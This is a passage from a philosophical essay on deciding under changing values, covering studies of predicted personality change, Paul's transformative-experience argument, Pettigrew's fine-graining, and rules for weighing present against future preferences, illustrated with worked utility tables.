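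Surveys of parental regret don't show whether parents' values changed, because a parent who says they would not have children again is judging by the values they hold now. Some parents might regret the decision because they still want their old life. Others might have come to value family just as they expected but regret having children because of poverty or a painful divorce. A regret rate is useful for estimating how likely a bad outcome is, but it can't replace measurements of parents' values before and after the birth.

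Religious commitment changes little on average. Wright and colleagues estimate that religion is 0.35 standard deviations more important to people at 90 than at 15, and that church attendance is the same at both ages. Childbirth doesn't seem to shift spirituality much either. In *Stability and change of spirituality following childbirth* (2026), a study of 69 first-time mothers and 69 first-time fathers in Switzerland, the average change was −0.06 standard deviations for mothers and zero for fathers. With samples this small, the true average change could still be about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

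Averages of this kind are a poor guide to conversion, because a few people may change completely while most stay the same. If one person in fifty finds a faith and another loses theirs, the average barely changes. To forecast a conversion, we would need to know how often people with a similar upbringing and similar friends gain or lose a faith. Even with a good estimate of that rate, we wouldn't know what the convert will come to want, since joining a contemplative order and joining a campaigning church lead to different lives.

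### Asking people to predict themselves

A forecaster could also ask the person how they expect to change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television show. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 completed a short personality test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to complete it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years.

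The researchers compared how much people expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the last one. On average, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was larger when 2,717 people rated Schwartz's values. In another study, 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby had changed or would change, and the older group again remembered more change than the younger group predicted. For both values and favourites, the gap narrowed with age but was still present among people over 50.

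A final study of 170 people tried to measure the error in dollars. Some participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to satisfy their present tastes, as Pettigrew's Erik would if he bought a theme park ticket for his ninetieth year.

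Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the concert comparison isn't fair, because people know what became of their old favourites. The band may have made weak albums since, or the fan may have seen it many times. His more basic objection is that the researchers never followed anyone over time to see how much they changed. People might predict their future change well but exaggerate their past change.

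Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a separate panel of 3,808 American adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two real tests, where a higher number means less change, was 0.52. It was 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. Memory therefore appeared accurate, while predictions understated change.

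This comparison is weaker than it looks, because mood and careless answers would lower the agreement between two tests taken years apart even if nobody had changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite research in which people's value scores, measured only six weeks apart, had an average correlation of 0.75. If personality tests contain similar noise, people changed less than the figure of 0.52 suggests, and the predictions may have been closer to the truth than the memories.

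Jarrett also notes that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Their best single prediction is no change, although they are sure they will change by a point. Quoidbach and colleagues scored the size of the predicted change, so this person would seem to have the illusion. The question about favourites has a similar problem. If someone has a 60% chance of keeping each of five favourites, "the same" is the best answer for each one, even though they should expect two of the five to change.

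One of the follow-up studies avoids this problem. The researchers simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, and predicted change was again smaller than remembered change. But the study still relies on memory, so none of the personality or values studies deals with both objections.

Later work gives the idea partial support. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no change in those traits over the next ten. That might be a reasonable belief about normal ageing rather than an illusion, since traits that develop in youth often level off. Wright and colleagues avoid the memory problem by comparing beliefs with measured change. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over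 a lifetime, and respondents rated the Big Five among those that change least. In the panels, those traits changed about as much as self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. But respondents were rating the population rather than predicting their own futures, and their scale had no units, so the result shows only that people underestimate personality change compared with change in other things.

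People probably underestimate how much they will change, but nobody knows by how much. A forecaster can start with a person's own prediction and widen the range around it. This tendency gives no reason to shift the forecast in any particular direction.

### A forecast for one person

Suppose a woman scores one standard deviation above average on how much she values security, which is higher than about five in six people. We can forecast her score in twelve years using the correlation of 0.44 from the Dutch panel. Ignoring any trend in the average, the best guess is that she will score 0.44 standard deviations above it. If scores follow a bell curve, she has about a 69% chance of still scoring above average.

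That forecast is for her answers to a questionnaire, based on answers she has given once. If she has said similar things for years, we can be more confident that security is one of her settled values and use the estimate of 0.8. Her chance of still being above average then rises to about 91%. The forecaster can adjust the range for other facts about her, such as her age, and should widen it if she is 21. If she is about to start a new career, the most relevant evidence is how that career has changed people who began with values like hers.

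For a decision such as Pettigrew's, the forecast assigns a probability to each possible future self. He might think that if he adopts, there is a 70% chance that he will come to have values like those of his friends with children, and a 30% chance that his values will stay close to what they are now. These numbers are illustrative, but Wehner's results are a good reason not to put the first near 100%. He can then add a column to his table for each possible future self.

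A particular person may not change as the members of a sample did. Most of the panel evidence comes from a few rich countries, and its findings about parenthood come from people who went on to have children, whereas the person consulting it might otherwise have decided against having them. People also know things about themselves that panels don't record, such as how they reacted to earlier upheavals. Even if the frequencies fit someone well, whether they should guide that person's choice is a separate question. A forecast that gives Pettigrew a 70% chance of coming to love family life leaves a 30% chance that he won't, and he can't tell from it which will happen.

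## Valuing an experience that cannot be known in advance

Even if Pettigrew knew for certain that adopting would give him the values of his friends with children, he would still have to judge how much a parent's life would be worth to him before he could compare it with his current life. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't do this in the usual way, by imagining what being a parent would be like.

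Her argument concerns *subjective value*, the part of an outcome's value that comes from what it is like for the person to live through it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, break the argument into steps. For someone deciding whether to have a child, they are roughly:

1. Having a child may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for this person.
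2. The person therefore can't know beforehand what that experience would be like.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience would be like can't rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome that consists largely of that experience.
4. Someone who can't judge that value can't rationally choose between having a child and not having one.
5. So this person can't make the decision rationally.

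Most of the dispute is over whether not knowing what an experience is like means not knowing its value. Paul defends this inference with the example of Mary in her black-and-white room. Before Mary sees red, she can't tell whether it will fill her with joy or fear. Even if someone assured her it would be joy, she still wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. Similarly, Paul thinks a person could know how likely they were to feel a certain amount of joy and stress as a parent, and still lack what they most wanted to know before giving up their present life.

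### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first, which Pettigrew shares, is that people work out what to prefer from their utilities. The second is that a rational person must do this while deciding. Alternatively, decision theory might judge only people's choices, and not how they reach them. Pettigrew's example is someone who always copies what Mary Poppins would wear, and so takes an umbrella on a day when taking one has the highest expected utility. On this view, that person is fully rational, and someone could rationally have a child without knowing what it would be worth to them, as long as they happened to choose the better option. If utilities merely summarise a person's preferences, the first assumption fails too, because there are no utilities to consult before forming those preferences. But neither view is much help to Pettigrew, who has to find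 some way of reaching a decision.

Paul also assumes that subjective value matters enough to decide the question, though she accepts that moral reasons sometimes settle it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes a woman who knows that if she had a child now, relatives who depend on her would go hungry. The woman doesn't need to know what motherhood is like to decide against it. For cases without such reasons, Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reports Paul's argument that the unknown part of an outcome's value could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the person knows. Several critics reply that people often have other sufficient reasons, such as how a choice fits with their commitments.

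If the argument works, it applies to far more than parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary has escaped from her room and someone asks her on a date. Accepting has some chance, however small, of eventually leading to her becoming a parent. To calculate the expected utility of accepting, she needs a utility for that outcome, and on Paul's view she can't have one. Almost any decision has some chance of leading to an unfamiliar experience, so almost no decision would be rational. This is a good reason to look for a mistake in the argument, though it doesn't show where the mistake is.

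### Knowing part of what it will be like

One reply is that people can know a good deal about parenthood before they become parents. Harman sometimes felt a parental love for her sister, who is seven years younger. She also watched a close friend raise a baby and was surprised by how much she loved the baby. When she had her own child, she felt a new kind of joy, but she had expected to, and loving her child felt much as she had imagined.

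Harman distinguishes not knowing which outcome will happen from not knowing what an outcome would be like. A woman considering pregnancy can't know whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will get postpartum depression, but she may know roughly what each possibility would be like, especially if she has been depressed before. Ordinary decision theory can handle the first kind of ignorance, so Paul needs the stronger claim that the person can't know what any of the outcomes would be like.

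The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two related replies. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parenthood usually involves too little sleep and money, which many people without children, such as graduate students in philosophy, know well. Amy Kind thinks imagination can build up by degrees, so someone who can imagine babysitting for the first time can work up from there towards imagining parenthood. Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, similarly argues that knowing what a life would be like is usually a matter of degree, and that people can get better at imagining it. Someone choosing between living in Tucson and New York is not in Mary's position, even if they have never lived in either city.

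Paul answers that parenthood was then not transformative for Harman. This protects the definition, but it means that Paul's argument applies to fewer people, and how many prospective parents it still covers is partly a question of fact. Woollard argues in *Mother Knows Best* that pregnancy, at least, is epistemically transformative, and that people who have never been pregnant face significant barriers to learning what it teaches. The reply that people can learn about a new experience from similar ones is weakest for someone who would gain or lose a whole sense, since they may have had no experience that is similar enough.

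According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, empirical work by Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) modelled how people handle the uncertainty of unfamiliar choices and concluded that "people can make informed decisions about trying unfamiliar things." On this account, people sort experiences into types and predict a new one from the closest type they know. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can judge it by the green and red grapes they have eaten, or by other fruit if they have never eaten a grape. This seems a plausible account of how people choose fruit, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable for parenthood, where the closest familiar experience may be a poor guide and a mistake is much more serious.

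A better test is whether people's predictions are accurate. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli of studies in which people predicted how they would feel after an event. People were no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. This undermines Paul's contrast between the two kinds of choice, though people may be bad at both. Paul could reply that predicting how happy you will be isn't the same as knowing what the experience will be like. But to calculate an expected utility, a person needs something much closer to a prediction of happiness.

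### Knowing the value without knowing the experience

Dougherty and colleagues argue that a person can judge the value of an experience without knowing anything about what it is like. Mary might prefer sugar to salt while her prison guard prefers salt, even if they experience the same tastes. What an experience is like therefore differs from how much someone values it, and a person can have evidence about one without the other. Few people know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but nobody needs to try it to know that it would be bad for them.

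Their main example is a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Entering it gives people an experience that almost none of them have had before. Thousands of customers have been in, every one of them says they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in. Harman makes the same argument with two mysterious boxes. People who open the first say that it was amazing and seem to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards, while people who open the second say that it was horrible and seem less happy from then on. Given this evidence, it's clear that the first box is the one to open.

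Reports about real experiences are more mixed. If half the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think she has an even chance of liking it. Dougherty and colleagues think she should then probably eat it if she likes taking risks and leave it if she doesn't. She could also watch how people behave, since someone who keeps buying durian probably enjoys it, whatever they say.

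These examples seem to refute the claim that nobody can judge the value of an unknown experience, but they don't show that other people's reports about parenthood are reliable. The vampires in Paul's thought experiment all recommend becoming a vampire, but the transformation may have distorted their desires. Harman points out that a parent can reasonably be glad that their child exists even if their own life would have gone better without children, so "I'm glad I did it" is weak evidence that it was good for them. She suggests asking parents why they judge their lives as they do, since their reasons may show whether the judgment reflects only attachment to the child they have. A friend who says that parenthood gave her a sense of purpose she had always lacked provides better evidence than one who says only that she couldn't imagine life without her son.

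### Spreading probability over possible utilities

Pettigrew calls the general method for using such evidence *fine-graining*. The person assigns probabilities to their own possible utilities. Someone who doesn't know how much they would value being a parent can treat "I become a parent and it is worth 10 to me" and "I become a parent and it is worth −12 to me" as separate possibilities. Each description includes the utility, so they only have to judge how likely each possibility is. Pettigrew treats uncertainty about his own utilities the same way he treats uncertainty about whether an adoption application would succeed.

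Suppose staying child-free is worth 4 to someone and parenthood would be worth 10, 2 or −12. The middle column of this table shows the probabilities they might use if they relied on what parents in general report, and the right-hand column shows the probabilities for a narrower group of parents who resemble them in some way.

| Utility of being a parent | Probability, from all parents | Probability, from a narrower group |
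|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −12 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Expected utility** | **4.7** | **0.3** |

Using the figures for all parents, the expected utility of parenthood is 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × (−12) = 4.7. This is more than 4, so they should have a child, even though they don't know what it would be like and can't tell which of the three utilities would be theirs.

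The calculation assumes that all the numbers are on the person's own scale. But parents say things like "it was the best thing I ever did" rather than reporting utilities. Such judgements compare parenthood with the rest of the parents' own lives, and the person has to work out what a similar judgement would mean in their own life. The reports also come from people who already have a parent's values, so using them gives some weight to the values the person would have later. Fine-graining addresses the difficulty Paul raises here, which is not knowing how much one would value an outcome, but it can't by itself justify giving weight to those later values.

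### Which parents to learn from

Sarah Moss objects that the person may have no right to rely on those probabilities. In her view, a degree of belief can be a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge. For example, two people might both be 60% confident that a coin will land heads, one because she knows how the coin is weighted and the other because he trusts an expert who, on this occasion, made the number up. Even if 60% is correct, only the first person knows that heads is 60% likely.

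Moss thinks that statistics about a large group often fail to give knowledge about one of its members. In an example that Pettigrew discusses, someone learns that about 0.7% of living people die each year and concludes that he has a 0.7% chance of dying in the next year. But he is 35, and the rate for 35-year-olds may be quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies her view to childbirth. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline an epidural doesn't know that she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous.

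The two columns of the table show how the choice of group can change the decision. Someone who uses the figures for all parents should have a child. If they are anxious, and the right-hand column describes anxious parents, the expected utility falls to 0.3 and they should stay child-free. They also belong to many other groups, perhaps including adoptive parents, gay fathers, and people with no family nearby. A narrower group may resemble them more closely, but its figures are less reliable because it contains fewer people. It is not obvious how narrow the group should be.

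If Moss is right, the person should choose using only the probabilities they know. Suppose they know only that the right figures are somewhere between the two columns. Neither a liberal nor a conservative rule then helps them much in choosing. The liberal rule permits any option that is best on at least one set of probabilities they can't rule out, so it permits both. The conservative rule permits only an option that is best on all such sets, so it permits neither.

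Pettigrew points out that this problem does not depend on transformative experience. A doctor may know from trials that a treatment cures 98% of patients and severely harms the other 2%, and be unable to rule out that her patient belongs to a group that fares much worse. By Moss's standard, she doesn't know the patient's chances either. But it seems too strict to conclude that the trial results give her no reason to choose the treatment.

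His solution is to include uncertainty about the groups in the calculation. Suppose an anxious person has seen figures for all parents but none for anxious ones. They think there is a 10% chance that the right-hand column describes anxious parents, and a 90% chance that anxious parents are like everyone else. The expected utility of having a child is then 0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 4.26, and they should still have one. If they put the chance that the right-hand column applies at 30%, the expected utility is 3.38 and they shouldn't, with the answer changing at about 16%.

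I think this is the right way to handle the problem, and Pettigrew is also right that knowledge is too high a standard. He asks whether we would rather know that rain is at least 50% likely, or have a justified belief, short of knowledge, that it is at least 90% likely. The second seems at least as useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. But Moss's objection still has some force in practice. A person can rarely say whether there is a 10% or a 20% chance that their anxiety would make such a difference, and in this example that gap is enough to change the decision. When two options are this close, the calculation is mostly useful for showing which further facts are worth finding out.

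### Deciding for oneself

Paul accepts that people could assign probabilities in this way, but thinks a major decision made like this would not be authentic. When someone chooses between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, they remember both flavours and imagine eating each. Someone who decides to have a child because of other parents' reports has not imagined their own future like this. Paul thinks they would be alienated from the decision. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, she warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality rather than by personal deliberation."

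Pettigrew replies that learning from other people differs from deferring to them. A person who adopts the majority's moral view because they lack the courage to follow their own has replaced their own values with someone else's, whereas a person who consults other parents is trying to learn their own utilities, using the reports as evidence. Villiger has proposed a way of choosing that he thinks satisfies Paul's own standard, in which a person reflects on their past and present desires and also uses other people's reports.

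Ismael disagrees with Paul about what authenticity requires. She argues that for Sartre and de Beauvoir, it meant living on one's own terms, without being ruled by other people's ideas of duty or by addiction or infatuation. It didn't require a person's choices to follow from values they already had. On this view, someone who marries in good faith expects the marriage to change them in ways they can't predict, and can accept that without being inauthentic.

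Many people share Paul's discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a 2022 study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people considered imaginary choices, such as one between two romantic partners. They were told to suppose that a method they believed accurate had picked one partner as the better match, but that the other felt right. Most leaned strongly towards the partner who felt right, and in general people favoured intuition more when they thought a choice involved authenticity. The study doesn't show that ignoring an accurate method is rational, but it suggests that many people lose something they value when they rely on statistics. Paul's objection is more convincing as a description of that loss than as an argument that they can't choose rationally.

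### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is for a person to ask whether they want to discover what durian tastes like, instead of whether they would enjoy it. They can answer the first question without knowing the taste. Someone deciding whether to have a child can likewise ask whether they want to find out what life as a parent is like and who they would become. Paul calls the value of finding out *revelatory value*, and it doesn't depend on whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

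Pettigrew objects that this does not change the decision. The only way to discover the taste of durian is to eat it, so choosing to discover it and choosing to eat it have the same outcomes. The only difference is that the person now ignores everything about those outcomes except their novelty. Pettigrew sees no better reason to do this than to consider only their moral or aesthetic value. If the difficulty is that one part of the value is unknown, it would be more natural to leave out only that part.

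Villiger adds that Paul's argument against relying on moral and other known values also seems to apply to discovery. If the unknown quality of parenthood could be bad enough to outweigh those values, it could also be bad enough to outweigh the value of finding out. Agnes Callard objects that the proposal is of little use to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as joining the army and joining a monastery, because both would be discoveries. She prefers an account on which people gradually work towards values they don't yet fully understand.

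Becoming a parent to satisfy one's curiosity also seems to show too little concern for the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia fairly suggests that Paul could say the same of having a child for one's own happiness. But a person who cares only about discovery has no reason to prefer a good experience to a bad one, which would be a strange way to choose even if the choice affected nobody else.

A person can still value finding out what parenthood is like, however it turns out, and can add that value to all three utilities in the table. With the figures for all parents, this strengthens the case for having a child. With the figures for the narrower group, having a child becomes the better choice only if discovery is worth more than 3.7, which is nearly as much as the child-free life.

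### Possibilities that never came to mind

Fine-graining requires a list of possibilities, and a person may leave some out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nomy Arpaly thinks that people often fail to predict an experience because some of its details never occur to them. Few people have considered, for example, that hot coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. Similarly, someone considering parenthood may think about tiredness, money and love, but never consider that raising a child could set them against their own parents.

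Someone who has never thought of a possibility hasn't assigned it any probability, not even a low one. Many philosophers advise people never to give a possibility a probability of zero, but nobody can follow that advice for a possibility they haven't thought of. The usual rule for learning doesn't help either, since it only shifts probability among possibilities already on the list. Decision theorists call the addition of new possibilities *awareness growth*. Villiger reports that Steele and Stefánsson (2022) treat the problem of transformative experience as an instance of it.

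Other people's reports help more than imagination does. A parent who regrets having children has taken into account whatever went wrong, including things a prospective parent has never thought of. Mary can trust the Mystery Closet for the same reason. A list of possible utilities based on reports is therefore safer than a list of events the person has imagined. But this works only if the people reporting have faced the same possibilities, so it would not help the first people to receive a new kind of sensory implant.

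The person could add a row to the table for "something I haven't thought of" and reduce the other probabilities in proportion. If the new row gets a probability of 5%, the other rows contribute 0.95 × 4.7, or about 4.47, and having a child is still the better choice as long as the average utility of the unknown possibilities is above −9.3. If the row gets 10%, that threshold rises to −2.3. Leaving the row out gives the same answer as assuming that the unknown possibilities have the same average utility as the known ones, 4.7.

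I don't know of a satisfactory way to choose these two numbers.

Surveys of parents can't provide information about possibilities that the surveyed parents did not face. Villiger reports that Marcus Arvan advises people to cultivate resilience and accept that nobody can plan a life beyond a certain point. This advice doesn't tell anyone which option to take, but it does affect the calculation, because a person who copes well with surprises can reasonably expect the unknown possibilities to be less bad for them.

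## Serving present or future preferences

A person may have a good forecast of how they will change and a fair estimate of what each outcome would be worth to them at each time, but they still need a rule for choosing between these sets of utilities. The two simplest rules use the person's preferences at a single time, either when they choose or when they live with the results.

### The preferences held when choosing

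Under the present-only rule, a person calculates each option's expected utility from their current utilities, even if they know those utilities will change. The main argument for the rule is that people choose in order to achieve their aims, and their present aims are the only ones they have. Blandine no longer wants to be a musician, so it would be odd to tell her to join the band to become one. Defenders of the rule apply the same reasoning to goals a person has not yet acquired.

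The rule doesn't tell people to neglect their old age. Most people already want to be comfortable later, and that present desire gives them a reason to save. But the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought it clearly irrational to act on some present desires about the future, such as a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Humeanism is the view that people have a reason to do something only if it fulfils a current desire or is a means to fulfilling one. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) argues that this view can account for both prudence and other actions that aim at future things. Even so, someone who buys a persimmon today will have a fruit they don't want if the desire is gone tomorrow.

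Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity underlies much of this debate, objected that a person's future reasons can have authority now. If someone knows they will have good reason to want a pension, that seems to matter today, whatever they want today. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is partly right, and that future reasons sometimes have this authority. Philosophers who derive all reasons from desires disagree about whether only current desires can be a fundamental source of reasons.

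The present-only rule is least convincing when a slight present preference conflicts with a strong later one. In the illustrative figures for Pettigrew's decision about adopting, his present values favour staying child-free by 5 to 4.8, and a parent's values favour adopting by 9 to 3. Under the rule, he should not adopt, however strongly a parent's values favour adopting. A defender can reply, as Moss does, that Pettigrew's present utilities already cover any concern for his later values, but he must still decide how much to care about those values.

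Bricker's *Prudence* describes a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust at what he now sees as a wasted life. If he always acted on his preferences at the time, he did nothing imprudent under the present-only rule. Yet a judgement about prudence seems to concern his life as a whole. The case is a strong objection to the rule only if he could have foreseen the regret. It also doesn't show that the old man is right, since the young man might have been just as disgusted by the life his older self would have chosen.

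### Binding a later self

Some people can act on their present preferences by restricting what they can do later. Pettigrew retells Parfit's case of a nineteenth-century Russian count, whom Pettigrew calls Pyotr. Pyotr will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He is a socialist and wants the peasants who farm the land to own it, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals as they grew older. He signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants, arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. By the time his father dies, Pyotr has become as bourgeois as he feared, and he asks Anna to cancel the document.

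Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the man Anna made her promise to. He therefore can't release her, just as Pettigrew can't release his father from a promise made to his mother.

A simpler explanation is that Anna promised to refuse this very request, and the promise would have been worthless if the request could release her from it. She can have a duty to keep the promise even if Pyotr is the same person in every sense that matters.

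Our judgement about Anna may also depend on what we think of land reform. Suppose a young landowner fears becoming a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. Decades later, he wants to give it to the peasants. Few people would be as sure that she should stop him as they are that Anna should refuse Pyotr. If that is right, part of the case for Anna's refusal comes from sympathy with young Pyotr's ideals, which is no reason to favour a person's earlier preferences in general.

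Fernando's pledge of part of his pension to charity involves no promise to another person. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the pledge, even though he expects to prefer leaving the money to his children, because his values in retirement will be far from his present ones and should count for less. Pettigrew adds that Fernando shouldn't decide against it merely because his retired self will want the money very badly. But the retired Fernando could make the same argument about his younger self, whose values are just as far from his, and the younger man gets what he wants only because he decides first.

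Binding oneself is easiest to defend when the person wants the restriction beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Ulysses wants to steer towards the Sirens only while he can hear them, so he has good reason to have his sailors tie him to the mast. The same applies to many ordinary lapses. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) points out that to manage ourselves responsibly, we must predict and guard against our own procrastination, anger and errors of judgement. This can mean doing things that a better or stronger person would avoid. For example, someone who often starts arguments late in the evening might leave a party early, even though it would be friendlier to stay.

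Fernando's case is different, because he won't see his wish to help his children as a lapse, and he may hold it for the rest of his life. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) discusses what earlier selves owe later ones in such cases, emphasising that an earlier self can limit a later one's choices but the later self can't do the same in return. To correct for this, she adapts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. In her view, later selves have a "right to an open present", which requires earlier selves to protect whatever anyone would need to pursue their values, such as health, education and an adequate income. A young athlete may specialise in sport, for instance, but should also get an education that makes other careers possible.

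This seems a good minimum standard. Fernando's pledge probably meets it because he would keep nine-tenths of his pension, whereas a pledge of the whole pension might not. Pyotr's document meets it only if he would have enough to live on without the land. Viganò also thinks that a later self whose core principles have changed may abandon the earlier self's plans, which is what Pyotr was trying to prevent. Her standard doesn't settle who should decide about money the later self could do without. The best case for binding the later self on that money is usually that someone else has a claim on it.

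### Planning for a change one can foresee

A person who expects their values to change also has to decide how far to rely on their own plans. The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem in the 1950s, and Peter Hammond developed the contrast between *naive* and *sophisticated* choice in the 1970s. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended a third approach, *resolute* choice. A three-step example shows how these approaches differ.

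Ines has just finished law school and wants to run a free legal clinic. Her plan is to earn money at a corporate firm for five years and then open a well-funded clinic, but she expects that working at the firm will make her care more about income and status. She has these decisions to make:

1. This week, she can sign a contract with the clinic's trustees under which she loses much of her savings if she doesn't leave the firm after five years.
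2. Next month, she either joins the firm or opens a clinic immediately, with very little money.
3. After five years at the firm, she either leaves to open the clinic or stays.

| Path, without the contract | Utility by her values today | Utility by her values after five years at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm for five years, then a well-funded clinic | 10 | 6 |
| Poorly funded clinic now | 6 | 2 |
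| Firm for her whole career | 0 | 9 |

Suppose that signing the contract makes the outcome 2 points worse for her on either scale, whatever she does next, and that breaking it makes the outcome another 5 points worse by her later values.

A naive planner picks the path that looks best today and assumes that she will follow it. As a naive planner, Ines doesn't sign, because she values joining the firm and leaving after five years at 10 and signing at only 8. She joins the firm, but five years later staying is worth 9 to her and leaving is worth 6, so she stays. By the values she had when she made the plan, this is the worst of the three paths.

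A sophisticated planner predicts what she will do at the last step and works backwards. Without the contract, Ines would stay at the firm, so joining is worth 0 by her values today, while opening the clinic now is worth 6. With the contract, staying would be worth 9 − 2 − 5 = 2 by her later values and leaving would be worth 6 − 2 = 4, so she would leave. Joining and then leaving is worth 10 − 2 = 8 by her values today, so she signs, joins the firm, and leaves after five years. If the trustees don't offer a contract, she opens the poorly funded clinic now.

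A resolute planner chooses the best plan and then carries it out because she has adopted it. If Ines is resolute, she saves the cost of the contract, joins the firm, and leaves after five years, although by then she would rather stay. This outcome is worth the full 10 by her original values.

McClennen's argument for resolute choice is strongest when no contract is available. In that case, sophisticated Ines opens the poorly funded clinic, which is worse than the original plan by both her present values (6 against 10) and her later ones (2 against 6). Both her present self and the lawyer she would become at the firm would prefer her to be someone who keeps to her plans. But once she has her savings, staying at the firm is worth 9 to her and leaving is worth 6, and abandoning the plan can't take away the five years she has already had.

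Whether she should leave seems to depend on why she wants to stay. If she still believes in the clinic and just doesn't want to give up a large salary, keeping to the plan is a reasonable way to resist temptation. If she now thinks the clinic would do little good, the plan alone is a weak reason to spend her career there, unless her past wishes still count for something. The sophisticated method avoids this question because it never requires her to act against her preferences at the time. But the contract works by making it expensive for her to act on a new opinion, even one she has good reasons for.

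### Being glad afterwards

Under the future-only rule, a person chooses according to the preferences they will hold when they live with the results. The rule is easy to apply if those preferences will be the same whatever the person chooses. Erik probably won't enjoy rollercoasters at ninety whether or not he buys the ticket, so by this rule he shouldn't buy it. The main argument for the rule is that the later self has to live with the decision and often understands it better.

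People often apply the rule by asking whether they will be glad of a choice. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, gives the example of deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. This reasoning looks good, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way, because she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Most people would think she should wait.

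One response is that the mother's later gladness would be a mistake. Harman disagrees. She sets aside cases in which gladness does come from a mistake, such as when a drug makes a person happy with terrible decisions, but she holds that the mother's gladness can be reasonable even if her life would have gone better had she waited.

Harman thinks the fault is in a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, they should have that preference now. It resembles van Fraassen's principle about beliefs. But beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, whereas what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. The mother's love for her child justifies her later preference, but the girl can't yet love a child she hasn't conceived. Being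 glad later is a good guide only when it indicates that the choice is best in the ways the person should care about, as it did with the paper.

Harman applies this account to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the adult their child has become. This application is more controversial because Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects that assumption and thinks that the parents may make the right choice for a bad reason. She thinks the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one option. She cites a supposedly true story about an old French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father might have predicted this gratitude correctly, but he also needed to consider how his son would have felt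 about growing up with unbroken legs.

Pettigrew's character Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no risk. She strongly prefers to have a healthy child. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she wouldn't swap them for the healthy child she could have had. Suppose she now assigns a utility of 8 to having the healthy child and 2 to having the ill one, and that whichever child she has, she will then assign 10 to having that child and 3 to having had the other.

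Deborah will therefore be glad whichever option she chooses. Having the child she chose will be worth 10 to her in both cases, so her future preferences don't favour either option. Pettigrew concludes that she should wait, because her present preferences break the tie. This seems right, though much of the reason to wait may be moral rather than about what she wants.

The future-only rule gives a much worse result if the figures change slightly. Suppose parents become slightly more attached to a child they expect to fall ill, so that the figures are 11 for the ill child and 10 for the healthy one. Under the rule, Deborah should then conceive now.

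Pettigrew also thinks that whether someone will be glad of their choice depends on the wrong comparison. In one of his examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first includes a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second includes a pill that makes people hate both, though the chocolate slightly less, followed by the chocolate. Anyone who picks the first menu will wish they had chocolate, and anyone who picks the second will be glad they don't have sorbet, but the first is obviously better. The useful comparison is between how much a person would like the sorbet on the first menu and how much they would like the chocolate on the second.

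### Regret either way

Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years and knows that it would meet her present literary standards. But writing it would raise those standards, and the finished book would no longer meet them. She will therefore regret writing the novel if she does, and regret not writing it if she doesn't, since her standards will then stay the same.

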